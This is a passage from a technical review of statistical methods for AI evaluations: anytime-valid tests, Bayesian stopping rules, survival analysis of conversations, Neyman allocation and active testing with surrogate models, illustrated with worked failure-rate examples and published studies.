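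Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-process against the lower failure rate. If the true rate is 1%, the next run multiplies Λ by 5 with probability 0.01 and by 0.95/0.99 with probability 0.99, so the average multiplier is exactly one. An evaluator can therefore stop at any time and reject the 1% rate if Λ has ever reached 20. The average multiplier is below one for any smaller rate, so the evaluator can reject those rates on the same evidence.

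To show that a system is safe, the evaluator bets against the higher failure rate by inverting the ratio. Each clean run then multiplies the wealth by about 1.042, and each failure divides it by five. With no failures, the wealth passes 20 after 73 runs, which rejects every failure rate of 5% or more. A fixed test would need 59 clean runs. The evaluator could also reach 20 in 59 runs by betting everything on a perfect record, but a single failure would then reduce the wealth to zero. With the more careful bet, it takes about 39 clean runs to recover from one failure.

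A confidence sequence extends this to estimates. It is a series of intervals, one after each run, which all contain the true value at the same time with a stated probability. For a true value *θ* and intervals *C*<sub>*t*</sub>:

P(*θ* is outside *C*<sub>*t*</sub> for some *t*) ≤ *α*

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true failure rate with probability at least 1 − *α*, however long testing continues. An ordinary interval has this guarantee at only one sample size, fixed in advance. To build a confidence sequence, the evaluator runs one e-process against each possible failure rate and keeps the rates whose wealth hasn't reached 1/*α*. One simple e-process divides the average likelihood of the results, taken over all rates from 0 to 1, by their likelihood at the candidate rate. After 300 runs without a failure, the resulting 95% interval extends up to 2.9%,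 whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1%. With this choice of bets, the interval is wider because it lets the evaluator stop at any time and estimate any rate. A later section uses e-processes for regions that change as the results come in.

In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) tested whether choosing questions adaptively narrows a confidence sequence faster. They simulated language models answering 500 questions and counted how many were needed to make the interval narrower than a target width between 5 and 15 percentage points. The adaptive rules used the records of earlier models to predict which questions would be most informative. No rule was best in every setting, and uniform sampling was often competitive.

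Part of the reason is the correction for unequal sampling. One of the two methods in the study divides each surprise by the probability of picking that question. A question that is very unlikely to be picked can produce an enormous correction, so the method has to keep its bets small in case that question comes up. In one experiment, this method did much worse with adaptive choices than with uniform sampling, even though Hsu and Shekhar had given it every question's true probability of a correct answer. The adaptive rules also did worse when the new model differed from the earlier ones.

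The intervals contained the true score about as often as they should have, but the first experiment used only 50 simulated tests for each setting. The program also checked only 200 to 400 possible scores, and Hsu and Shekhar warn that this shortcut does not give a valid confidence sequence in general.

### Stopping when an estimate is precise enough

An evaluator who wants to estimate a rate rather than choose between two can stop once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, an AISI program that does this with Bayesian credible intervals. By default, optstop ends testing when the 97% credible interval, a range that contains 97% of the posterior probability, is less than 5 percentage points wide.

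It applies the rule at two levels. It stops repeating a single case when the results for that case are precise enough, and it stops testing a whole group, such as one model on one task, when the group's average is precise enough. A hierarchical model connects the two levels by assuming the failure rates in a group come from a shared distribution, so each case provides some information about the others. A second rule can end the testing if the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking.

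Pilditch tried this on nine combinations of task and scoring method, mostly with 200 cases and ten runs per case. Each test ran to the end while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. It would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the runs, 81% on average. With pass-or-fail scoring, it would have skipped between 59% and 84%. Stopping early would have changed the mean score by an average of 0.6 percentage points and by 2.2 at most.

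These tests measured capabilities, and all nine compared average scores, which suits early stopping. In the three tests with continuous scores, optstop would have stopped after 54 to 142 runs, leaving at least 58 of the 200 cases untested. A failing region among those cases could have gone unnoticed without much effect on the average.

Rare failures cause a related problem, because the interval is narrowest when nearly all results are the same. In a simplified version of the rule, with independent runs and a Beta(1, 1) prior, 68 clean runs narrow the 97% interval to less than 5 percentage points. A system that fails on 1% of runs would still produce 68 clean runs in a row about half the time.

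As a safeguard, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated score is below 1%. In the simplified version, this raises the requirement to 348 clean runs, which a system with a 1% failure rate has only a 3% chance of producing. But Pilditch designed the safeguard for rare successes at difficult tasks, and it applies only at the low end of the scale. It therefore protects against missing rare failures only if the evaluator scores failure as 1 and safe behaviour as 0.

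A narrow interval can also miss the true average. In simulations of the pass-or-fail model, intervals that should have contained the true average 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch therefore describes the rule as guaranteeing an interval's width but not its coverage. The method also assumes that cases come in random order, but the evaluation software that optstop works with doesn't shuffle them by default. Choosing cases adaptively can violate the same assumption, so an evaluator can't simply add optstop to the methods in later sections.

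### Whether a posterior needs correcting

Pilditch defends checking the posterior after every run by citing the stopping rule principle. Suppose an evaluator sees three failures in ten runs. Whether they planned ten runs or planned to stop at the third failure, the likelihood is proportional to *p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>7</sup>, where *p* is the probability of failure, and a Beta(1, 1) prior gives the same posterior, Beta(4, 8). The reason for stopping adds no information about *p*, so a Bayesian doesn't need to correct for the repeated checks.

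The result of a significance test depends on when the evaluator planned to stop. Suppose a system fails three of ten runs, with the third failure on the last run, and the evaluator tests whether its failure rate is below 50%. If the evaluator planned ten runs, the p-value is 17.2%, the chance that a system with a 50% failure rate would fail three times or fewer. If the evaluator planned to stop at the third failure, the p-value is 9.0%, the chance that such a system would take ten runs or more to fail three times. Bayesians find it strange that the evaluator's intentions should affect what the same ten results mean.

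Critics reply that the evaluator's choice of when to stop can produce a misleading posterior. Suppose a system fails exactly half the time. An evaluator starts from Beta(1, 1), checks after every run, and announces that the system fails more than half the time as soon as the posterior probability of this exceeds 95%. The evaluator will wrongly announce this within 20 runs 16.5% of the time, compared with 5.8% if they check only once, after run 20.

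Both sides can accept these numbers, because the 16.5% figure is for one particular failure rate and the Bayesian guarantee is an average over all of them. If failure rates across systems followed the evaluator's prior, at least 95% of the announcements would be correct under any stopping rule. Whether that average is good enough depends on how much the reader trusts the prior. A regulator may not want to rely on a prior chosen by the system's developer, and could instead use anytime-valid methods, whose error guarantee holds for every failure rate.

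The two approaches overlap. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. If a hypothesis allows many failure rates, the Bayes factor averages over them using a prior. When the evaluator fixes that prior in advance and tests against a single failure rate, the Bayes factor is an e-process, so Ville's inequality applies. Pilditch acknowledges that the stopping rule principle does not strictly cover optstop's decisions about individual cases, because optstop adjusts its prior for those to the results, though the principle does cover its decisions about whole groups.

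### Stopping within a conversation or agent run

So far, each run has counted as either a failure or clean. But a conversation or an agent's attempt at a task can last many steps, and the evaluator has to decide when to end it. If no failure has occurred by then, the run is censored, a term from medical statistics for patients who leave a study before the event of interest. If an evaluator cuts off a conversation after ten clean turns, they know only that any failure would have come after turn ten.

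Suppose an evaluator starts ten conversations and plans five turns for each. One fails at turn 2, and four others stop after turn 3 because their budget has run out. Of the remaining five, one fails at turn 4 and four finish without a failure. Counting the four shortened conversations as clean gives a failure rate of 20% by turn 5, which is too low if any of them would have failed later. Leaving them out gives 33% but discards their twelve clean turns.

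The Kaplan–Meier estimator uses each conversation for as long as it lasted. At each turn *k*, it divides the number of first failures, *d*<sub>*k*</sub>, by the number of conversations still under way, *n*<sub>*k*</sub>. The estimated chance of getting past turn *t* without a failure is the product, over all turns up to *t*, of:

1 − *d*<sub>*k*</sub>/*n*<sub>*k*</sub>

In this example, the estimated share of tests that have not failed by turn 5 is (1 − 1/10) × (1 − 1/5), or 72%, so the estimated failure rate is 28%. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses this estimator for the number of attempts before an agent first assists with a harmful request. Because every test in that study has the same maximum length, the estimated failure rate at each point equals the share of tests that have failed by then.

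The estimator assumes that the decision to cut a conversation short was unrelated to how likely it was to fail next. If a monitor ends conversations that seem likely to fail, the remaining ones will make the system look safer than it is. The estimator also can't be used to estimate the risk of failure at turns that no conversation reached. For example, a hundred ten-turn conversations use as many turns as twenty fifty-turn conversations, but even if all hundred are free of failures, they do not rule out a failure that appears only at turn thirty.

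Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to repeated responses to one prompt in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*. They ask how many responses it takes to get the first unsafe one. If the responses are independent and each is unsafe with probability *p*, it takes 1/*p* responses on average. If each response can depend on earlier ones, as in a conversation, this formula no longer applies, but the number of responses up to the first unsafe one is still well defined.

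For each new prompt, the method predicts a lower bound on the number of responses needed to get the first unsafe one. The bound holds for about 90% of prompts. The method tests its predictions on other prompts, giving more weight to results that the limits on responses made less likely to be seen. The evaluator can set different limits for different prompts, but must do so before seeing any responses. Extending a prompt's limit because its responses look worrying would make the limit depend on the outcome and invalidate the calibration.

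*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Maor Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) allows more adaptation. It builds on work by Davidov and colleagues and on *How many iterations to jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026), which is about dividing a budget between conversations. Tasks arrive one at a time, and before each one the method predicts an upper limit on how many steps the agent will need to succeed. The results of earlier tasks can influence both this prediction and how much of the budget the next task gets.

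A run that ends before the predicted limit may not show whether the prediction was right. Counting all such runs as mistakes makes later predictions too cautious, and ignoring them makes later predictions too optimistic. The method therefore chooses at random, with a known probability, whether to run each task up to its limit or not at all. If that probability is one in four, each observed mistake counts four times, to stand in for the ones the method missed. A further correction uses predictions for the tasks it didn't run to make the estimates less noisy without biasing them.

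In tests on software tasks, document retrieval and instruction following, the limits held close to the intended 90% of the time and were tighter than those from a simpler method that used only the reweighting. The 90% is an average over the series of tasks, so the limits could fail much more often for one kind of task. These experiments measured success, but Maor Lotan and colleagues note that the same approach could measure how long an agent runs before it does something unsafe. A safety evaluator would then usually want a lower limit instead of an upper one.

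## Repeating runs where the result is most uncertain

The runs that a stopping rule saves in one region can go to another. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, sets how many runs each region should get when the goal is to estimate an average failure rate.

### How Neyman allocation divides a budget

Suppose that region *h* makes up a share *w<sub>h</sub>* of the target mix, such as its share of real use. Each run there costs *c<sub>h</sub>*, and its result has standard deviation *σ<sub>h</sub>*, which for a failure rate *p* is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*). The evaluator does *n<sub>h</sub>* runs in the region, each on a new case, and weights each region's observed failure rate by its share. The variance of the resulting average is the sum, over all regions, of:

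*w<sub>h</sub>*²*σ<sub>h</sub>*²/*n<sub>h</sub>*

Because every run uses a new case, *σ<sub>h</sub>*² already includes both parts of the earlier formula for cases and repeats. One more run in region *h* reduces the variance by:

*w<sub>h</sub>*²*σ<sub>h</sub>*²/[*n<sub>h</sub>*(*n<sub>h</sub>* + 1)]

Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, show that when all runs cost the same, always giving the next run to the region with the largest reduction produces the best allocation for any total. If costs differ, the evaluator divides each reduction by *c<sub>h</sub>* to compare reductions per dollar. These become roughly equal across regions as testing continues. Since *n<sub>h</sub>*(*n<sub>h</sub>* + 1) is close to *n<sub>h</sub>*² for large samples, equal reductions per dollar mean that:

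*n<sub>h</sub>* is proportional to *w<sub>h</sub>σ<sub>h</sub>*/√*c<sub>h</sub>*

Suppose that 90% of a system's use is in a safe region where it fails 0.1% of the time, and 10% is in a risky region where it fails 20% of the time. The average failure rate is 2.09%. The standard deviations are about 0.032 and 0.4. Multiplying each region's share of use by its standard deviation gives 0.028 for the safe region and 0.040 for the risky one. With 1,000 runs at equal cost, Neyman allocation divides the runs in proportion to these products, so 58% of them go to the risky region.

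| Allocation | Runs in the safe region | Runs in the risky region | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to use | 900 | 100 | 0.411 points |
| Equal split | 500 | 500 | 0.220 points |
| Neyman | 416 | 584 | 0.216 points |

Proportional sampling would need about 3,600 runs to match the precision that Neyman allocation gets from 1,000. But the equal split does almost as well as Neyman allocation, so the evaluator can get most of the benefit without knowing the standard deviations precisely.

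If each run in the risky region cost four times as much, its share of the runs would fall from 58% to 41%, though those runs would use 74% of the money.

### Uncertainty and failure

Neyman allocation gives more runs to regions where results vary more, and these are not always the regions with the most failures. The standard deviation is largest at a failure rate of 50% and is the same at 20% and 80%. If the risky region failed 99% of the time, it would get only 26% of the runs. If it always failed, its standard deviation would be zero, and a few runs would be enough to establish the pattern.

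The same rule can divide a budget for human judging. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies it to audits of a model's answers, grouped by confidence score. Groups whose answers are almost all correct or almost all incorrect need few audits. The exact allocation can't be calculated beforehand because it depends on how often the answers in each group are correct, which the audit is meant to find out.

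### Learning the variances during the test

An evaluator who doesn't know the standard deviations can estimate them from a pilot, a small first round of runs. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, describes a two-step way to do this for repeated runs. The evaluator first runs every question the same number of times and calculates the standard deviation of each question's results, then divides the remaining runs among the questions in proportion to these standard deviations.

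This procedure can go badly wrong when the pilot is small. Suppose the evaluator in the example starts with 50 runs in each region. There is a 95% chance that the safe region will have no failures, which would make its estimated standard deviation zero. The rule would then put all 900 remaining runs in the risky region. The usual formula would give a standard error of about 0.13 points, because it treats the safe region's failure rate as known to be zero. But 50 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 6% there, which would more than triple the overall average.

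Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied this problem in experiments that compare two treatments. They found that Neyman allocation based on a small pilot can be less precise than an equal split. This can happen when outcomes vary about equally in both groups, because an equal split is then close to the best choice and errors in the pilot pull the allocation away from it. It can also happen when outcomes occasionally take extreme values, as they do when failures are rare, since nearly every result is zero and the few failures are far from the average.

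*When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes the loss to trusting a small estimate, and discusses a trimmed rule that limits how far the allocation can tilt. The evaluator could also use a posterior instead of the raw pilot results. Starting from Beta(1, 1), 50 clean runs give the safe region an expected variance of 0.0185, which is too high, whereas the raw estimate would be zero. With ten failures in 50 runs in the risky region, about 75% of the remaining runs would go to the safe region. That is more than it needs, but the standard error would still be about 0.26 points, compared with 0.41 for proportional sampling. Updating after each batch would move the allocation closer to the best one.

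TS-Neyman draws a plausible variance for each region from its posterior, so that regions with little data keep getting some runs. This is a form of Thompson sampling, described later. Morikawa and colleagues tested it on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, which they grouped by a model's confidence. It came within about 8% of the efficiency of an allocation based on the true variances, and had 7 to 14% less mean squared error than an equal split. Rules that treated variance estimates from a small pilot as exact could do more than ten times worse. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) instead estimates the variation with a surrogate, as the next section describes.

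### Repeated runs on a fixed set of tasks

*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) uses Neyman allocation to decide how often to repeat each task in a fixed benchmark. Every task counts equally, so each task's number of runs should be proportional to the standard deviation of its results. After a pilot that runs every task the same number of times, a hierarchical model uses the results of all the tasks to improve the variance estimate for each one. The estimate stays above zero even for a task whose pilot runs all passed or all failed, and each task gets at least one more run.

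Pooling all of a task's runs into one average would bias the estimates, making rare failures look rarer than they are. A task that happened to have no failures in the pilot would get few new runs to correct its estimate, while a task with some failures would get more. Shen and colleagues avoid this by averaging the pilot and later runs separately, then combining the two averages with a weight they set before testing.

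They tested the method on six language models and 18 groups of mathematics, science and programming problems, using 1,024 recorded responses per problem to simulate evaluations. With an average of eight runs per task, the variance was 12.8% lower than with uniform sampling, which would have needed about 15% more runs to get the same precision. With 64 runs, the variance was 33.6% lower, and uniform sampling would have needed about 50% more runs. An allocation based on the true pass rates would have reduced the variance by about 60%, so a large part of the possible gain was lost because those rates were unknown. The method did slightly worse than uniform sampling in only one of the 107 combinations of model and benchmark that they analysed.

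Waiting for the pilot to finish can leave computers idle. A second version of the method starts some later runs early, based on partial pilot results, and discards any that the final allocation doesn't include. It chooses which runs to keep by their order in the plan. If it kept the runs that finished first, and refusals were shorter than harmful responses, it would keep too many refusals and understate the failure rate.

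### When every estimate must be accurate

An average over many cases can be precise even if the estimates for some of them are poor. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) try to limit the largest error on any single case. They consider a language-model judge whose scores for the same response vary between queries. With a fixed budget of queries, they aim to estimate the judge's average score for each prompt-response pair.

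If the variances are known, the ROBIN algorithm gives the next query to the pair with the largest *σ*²/*n*, the variance of its current average. This makes the standard errors roughly equal, so each pair's number of queries is proportional to its variance rather than its standard deviation. A pair with twice the standard deviation of another gets four times as many queries, whereas Neyman allocation would give it twice as many.

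For unknown variances, the paper proposes ROBIN-HOOD, which first queries every pair the same number of times. It then applies the same rule using an upper confidence bound for each variance, a deliberately high estimate that falls towards the measured variance as data accumulate. Pairs with little data therefore get extra queries in case their variance is higher than first measured.

The method guarantees that, with high probability, the largest error is at most a constant times the square root of the sum of the variances divided by the budget, apart from a factor that grows slowly with the number of pairs and queries. For uniform sampling, the bound uses the number of pairs times the largest variance instead of the sum of the variances. Adaptive allocation therefore helps most when a few pairs have much noisier scores than the rest.

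Saha and colleagues tested the algorithms on 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, a dataset of responses with human ratings. Two small language models scored each pair 30 times for each of four qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, on a scale from 0 to 4. Simulated tests then drew from these scores. With 50,000 queries, ROBIN-HOOD's largest error was 16 to 36% smaller than uniform sampling's, depending on the model and the quality.

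They conclude that ROBIN-HOOD needs about half as many queries as uniform sampling. Their results support this in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, where ROBIN-HOOD's error with 50,000 queries was smaller than uniform sampling's with 100,000. In the other four, it was larger. When GPT-4.1 nano scored helpfulness, for example, ROBIN-HOOD had an error of 0.265 with 50,000 queries, compared with 0.291 for uniform sampling with 100,000. For complexity, the errors were 0.368 and 0.320.

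The length of the opening phase had a large effect on ROBIN-HOOD's error. Saha and colleagues used about 20 queries per pair, which they chose because it worked well in these same experiments. With about 11, the error levelled off and was no better than uniform sampling's after 50,000 queries. The theoretical guarantee doesn't cover either setting, because at the error probability used in the main experiments it requires nearly 400 opening queries per pair, or about four times the 100,000-query budget. The guarantee also assumes normally distributed noise, though Saha and colleagues say the analysis extends to other kinds.

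### Counting cases above a limit

When the target is the number of cases above a limit, the evaluator only needs to know which side of the limit each case is on. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, developed a method for this and have since extended it. In terms of failures, it works as follows:

1. Give each prompt a Beta distribution for its failure rate, and update it after every run of that prompt.
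2. For each prompt *m*, calculate *q<sub>m</sub>*, the posterior probability that its failure rate is above the limit. The expected count is the sum of these probabilities. Because the model treats prompts as independent, the variance of the count is the sum of *q<sub>m</sub>*(1 − *q<sub>m</sub>*).
3. For each prompt, calculate what this variance would be after one more failure and after one more clean run. Average the two according to how likely each outcome is, and subtract the result from the current variance.
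4. Run the prompt with the largest expected reduction, then repeat from step 1.

In the earlier example with a limit of 40%, one case was almost certainly above the limit after nine failures in eleven runs, while a case with two clean runs had a 22% probability of being above it. Another run is expected to reduce the variance by about 0.022 for the case with two clean runs and 0.000007 for the case with nine failures, so the uncertain case goes next. Neyman allocation for an average would keep giving the failing case many runs if its results stayed this variable, but those runs would barely improve the estimate of the count.

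Kher and colleagues compared this method with uniform sampling on four benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a judge chose between two models' answers to 80 prompts. On JailbreakBench, they measured how often GPT-4o mini refused 100 harmful prompts. The other two benchmarks tested agents on 15 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld and 27 web-search questions from GAIA. They simulated each evaluation 1,000 times using stored runs.

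The adaptive method estimated the count equally well with 43 to 44% fewer runs on average on the agent benchmarks, and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench. On GAIA, it needed about 8 runs per question instead of 14. A version with Thompson sampling did slightly worse than the one described above.

These savings measure how quickly the estimate approaches the posterior after all the stored runs, which may differ from the true count. After ten runs per question on GAIA, uniform sampling's error relative to this posterior was 3.4 times the adaptive method's. The ratio was only 1.1 when Kher and colleagues instead measured error against a simple count based on each question's observed success rate. That count is itself noisy because there are just 20 stored runs per question.

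### Why JailbreakBench showed no gain

The adaptive method had no significant advantage in the main experiment on JailbreakBench, which counted the prompts that GPT-4o mini refused more than 95% of the time. In the stored runs, the model refused about 95 of the 100 prompts that often. A fixed test needs 59 runs without a failure to confirm that a prompt's failure rate is below 5%, or about 5,600 runs for 95 prompts, but the experiment's whole budget was 5,000. The adaptive method therefore had few easy prompts to take runs from.

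When the required refusal rate was between 50% and 80%, most prompts needed only a few runs, and the adaptive method saved 54 to 84% of the budget. At 90%, the adaptive method never reached and held uniform sampling's final accuracy. An evaluator who sets a strict limit on failures may therefore save little when most cases are close to perfect.

But even uniform sampling can find an unsafe exception among mostly safe cases. The repeated runs gave a 90% probability that, for at least one of the harmful prompts, GPT-4o mini refused less than 2% of the time.

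### Sensitivity to the prior and the model

The prior has the most influence when there are few runs per prompt. Kher and colleagues tried five priors, from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(0.1, 0.1), which puts most of its probability near 0% and 100%. With an average of five runs per prompt, the choice of prior changed the error in the count less under adaptive allocation than under uniform sampling on three of the benchmarks. On GAIA, for example, the error varied by 2.6 questions under adaptive allocation, compared with 3.3 under uniform sampling.

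On JailbreakBench, changing the prior changed the error by about 70 prompts out of 100 under adaptive allocation and about 60 under uniform sampling. With a strict limit and few runs, the prior largely determines the answer. After five runs without a failure, Beta(1, 1) gives a 26% probability that a prompt's failure rate is below 5%, while Beta(0.1, 0.1) gives 89%. The adaptive method had tried only 26% of the prompts after an average of one run per prompt, but had tried all of them after an average of four.

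An unsuitable model can cause larger errors. In another experiment, Kher and colleagues estimated how many responses a judge would usually give the top score. For some responses, the judge's scores clustered at both ends of the scale, but one of their models assumed that each response's scores were normally distributed around a single average. Adaptive allocation concentrated the runs on these responses, and the model assigned high probability to wrong answers sooner. Its 90% intervals contained the true count in only 13 to 23% of simulations. A more flexible model did not have this problem.

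To compare two systems fairly, the method can run both on the prompt that gives the largest combined reduction in variance. In a simulation with 50 prompts and 25 runs per system, this identified the better system 84% of the time, compared with 73% for uniform sampling. Choosing prompts separately for each system raised that figure to 92%, but nearly always gave the two systems different tests.

### Using repeats to measure precision

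In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a budget between covering tasks and repeating some of them. They choose all the runs before seeing any results, so their method is not adaptive. They repeat tasks to show how precise the estimate is.

Suppose an evaluator plans five runs on each of 880 tasks but has the budget for only 1,100 of those 4,400 runs. The method runs every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If all five runs of each task would have the same outcome, one run per task gives the same average as all 4,400 runs, but the evaluator can't know this without repeats. If few of the 220 pairs disagree, most of the remaining runs would probably match those already observed for the same task, which justifies a narrower confidence interval.

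Cheng and colleagues tested this method with recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that measures capability rather than safety. They compared it with choosing 1,100 of the 4,400 runs at random, which would leave out about 209 tasks. The method's 95% intervals were narrower on average for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. On the same sampled runs, intervals calculated without the disagreements were typically more than twice as wide as intervals calculated with them.

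They also proved a limit on what adaptive allocation can add. If the runs within each task all agree, repeating a fixed share of the tasks makes the interval's width shrink in inverse proportion to the number of tasks, rather than to its square root. Choosing later runs from earlier results can't improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The unobserved runs could include a few opposite outcomes, and until one is observed, an adaptive evaluator has no information about where to look.

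The advantage largely disappeared in tests on recorded runs of coding agents, with up to two attempts in each planned run. The intervals were narrower than those from random sampling in only 6 of 144 conditions. Cheng and colleagues had already seen these outcomes when they planned the comparison. They warn that their efficiency estimates are not safety guarantees and do not rule out unobserved failures.

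## Choosing test cases with a predictive model

With most of the methods so far, the evaluator learns about a case only by running it. A surrogate model can guide the choice of cases from the start by predicting how the system will do on each one. In active testing, the evaluator uses a surrogate to decide which cases to judge, then reweights the results to estimate the average for the whole test set.

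### The active testing loop

Suppose that a test set has *N* cases and the evaluator can afford to judge *M* of them. Each result has a loss, a number that measures how badly the system did. In a safety test, the loss can be 1 for a failure and 0 for a clean run, so the average loss is the failure rate. The evaluator repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. The surrogate predicts the loss on every case that the evaluator hasn't judged yet.
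2. The evaluator gives each of these cases a selection probability, higher where the predicted loss is higher, and draws one at random.
3. The judge scores the system's result on that case, and the evaluator records the loss and the selection probability.
4. The evaluator may update the surrogate with the new result.

The judged cases will include too many failures, because the draw favours cases that seem likely to fail. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. If *ℓ<sub>i</sub>* is the loss on case *i*, and *π<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the case ends up among those judged, the estimated average is the sum, over the judged cases, of:

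*ℓ<sub>i</sub>*/(*Nπ<sub>i</sub>*)

A case with a one-in-ten chance of selection therefore counts ten times if it is selected. Averaged over many repetitions of the test, case *i* contributes *π<sub>i</sub>* × *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*/(*Nπ<sub>i</sub>*) = *ℓ<sub>i</sub>*/*N*, which is its share of the true average. The estimate is unbiased even if the surrogate's predictions are poor, as long as the evaluator knows the selection probabilities and keeps them above zero. A failing case with no chance of selection would never count, and the estimate would be too low.

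When the surrogate learns from each result, the evaluator can't calculate *π<sub>i</sub>* in advance, but does know the probability of each draw at the time. Let *q<sub>m</sub>* be the probability of choosing the *m*-th case from the *N* − *m* + 1 that remain. Dividing that case's loss by *q<sub>m</sub>* gives an unbiased estimate of the total loss on the remaining cases. Adding the losses already observed and dividing by *N* gives an unbiased estimate of the average. A weighted combination of the *M* estimates simplifies to the average of *v<sub>m</sub>ℓ<sub>m</sub>* over the judged cases, where:

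*v<sub>m</sub>* = 1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q<sub>m</sub>*) − 1]

Under uniform sampling, every weight is 1. With 100 draws from 1,000 cases, the first case drawn has a weight of 0.28 if the surrogate made it five times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling, and 9.1 if the surrogate made it a tenth as likely.

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) credit this estimator to Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), who showed that the unweighted average is biased, and credit active testing with an adaptive surrogate to Kossen, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021). The estimator works best when each case's probability of selection is proportional to its expected loss. If the predictions were perfect, every draw would give the same, correct estimate, because a case with twice the loss would be twice as likely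 to be drawn and would get half the weight.

### An example with 1,000 transcripts

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts of conversations with a model and wants to know how many contain a failure. A surrogate flags 100 of them as suspicious. The evaluator judges 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random within each group.

| Group | Transcripts | Judged | Failures found | Each judged transcript stands for | Estimated failures |
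|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 50 | 1 | 18 | 18 |

The raw failure rate is 21 out of 100, or 21%. The weighted rate is 58 out of 1,000, or 5.8%. Its standard error is about 1.8 points, and uniform sampling would need about 140 judged transcripts to match that.

The single unflagged failure represents 18 transcripts and adds 1.8 percentage points to the estimate. Without it, the estimate would be 4.0%, and with a second one it would be 7.6%. The unflagged group produced only one of the 21 failures but contributes about 93% of the variance. That transcript is worth rereading, because a judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would mark about one in 50 safe transcripts as a failure.

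If 18 unflagged transcripts contain failures, a new sample of 50 would miss all of them about 35% of the time. The estimate would then be about 4%, and the usual formula would understate the standard error at only 0.5 points, as it does for a small pilot that finds no failures. The estimate is still unbiased because the samples that include too many of these failures balance those that miss them. However, a surrogate that is confidently wrong about a few dangerous cases makes the estimate unstable and can make it look more precise than it is.

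### Cheap surrogates for large models

Early versions of active testing retrained the surrogate after each result, which takes a lot of compute when the surrogate is itself a large language model. Berrada and colleagues instead put a small set of labelled examples, usually 50, in a language model's prompt and never updated the surrogate. Because later choices no longer depend on earlier results, this version isn't adaptive, and the evaluator can draw all the cases at once.

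The method was tested on Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, which classified short texts, for example as positive or negative. Across four datasets and budgets of up to 400 labels, it reduced squared error by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling. Uniform sampling would need nearly 50% more labels to reach the same error. The 7-billion-parameter model also worked well as a surrogate for the 70-billion-parameter model.

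The dataset closest to safety testing contained sentences from a white-supremacist forum, which the models had to classify as hate speech or not. With 400 labels, active testing had a lower squared error than uniform sampling in 9 of 12 combinations of surrogate and tested model. Across the 12 combinations, its error ranged from 68% lower to 7% higher. This task measures how well a model recognises harmful text, not whether the model behaves harmfully.

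A surrogate with little useful information did limited harm to accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a small surrogate that barely beat guessing gave errors similar to those of uniform sampling. In one of the hardest combinations, a somewhat better surrogate gave a squared error 30% higher than uniform sampling did after 400 labels.

### Confident mistakes

Confident mistakes did much more harm. On a set of film-review sentences, using the 70-billion-parameter model as its own surrogate gave a squared error 3.4 times that of uniform sampling after 400 labels. Berrada and colleagues traced this to incorrect labels in the dataset. The surrogate and the tested model both gave the right answer to the mislabelled sentences with high confidence, so these sentences were unlikely to be selected. When one was selected, its wrong label produced a large loss, which the weighting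 then multiplied. Removing the 136 cases with the largest losses, about two thirds of them mislabelled, solved the problem. A safety evaluator can't remove such cases so freely, because they may be the failures the test is meant to find.

An evaluator who runs a test only once can't compare the estimate with the true average. Berrada and colleagues estimate the likely error by repeatedly resampling the weighted losses. In their experiments, 95% intervals for the size of the error contained the true value 88% of the time. But resampling only reuses observed results, so it would not reveal the danger in the transcript example if the sample had missed every unflagged failure.

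*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* reports that the original weighting also fails when models write out full answers. Two adaptations of it failed to beat uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. Language models are often overconfident, and the surrogate sometimes assigned high confidence to its answer on a question that was hard for the tested model. These questions were therefore unlikely to be selected, and when they were selected, their large weights dominated the estimate.

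The paper's alternative is to group the cases, as in the transcript example. The surrogate answers each question ten times, and the method measures how much the answers differ in meaning, a quantity called semantic entropy. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one group, and the rest form four groups of roughly equal size. The method then divides the budget using an approximation to Neyman allocation and chooses cases at random within each group. If *p* is the average share of a question's ten answers that agree with the most common one, each group's sampling rate is proportional to:

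√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.75

The square root can't exceed 0.5, so after 0.75 is added, the most heavily sampled group gets at most 1.67 times the sampling rate of the least sampled group. In the transcript example, the flagged group had nine times the rate of the unflagged one. The added 0.75 keeps any single result from counting too much, but it also limits how much the method can gain from good predictions.

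With 70 labels, the method's mean squared error was up to 28% lower than uniform sampling's. To reach the same precision, it needed 15 to 28% fewer labels, depending on the benchmark. The tests covered academic questions and image understanding, and every answer could be reduced to a standard form and checked automatically. Safety transcripts rarely have a single correct answer, so variation in a surrogate's responses may predict the tested model's failures less well.

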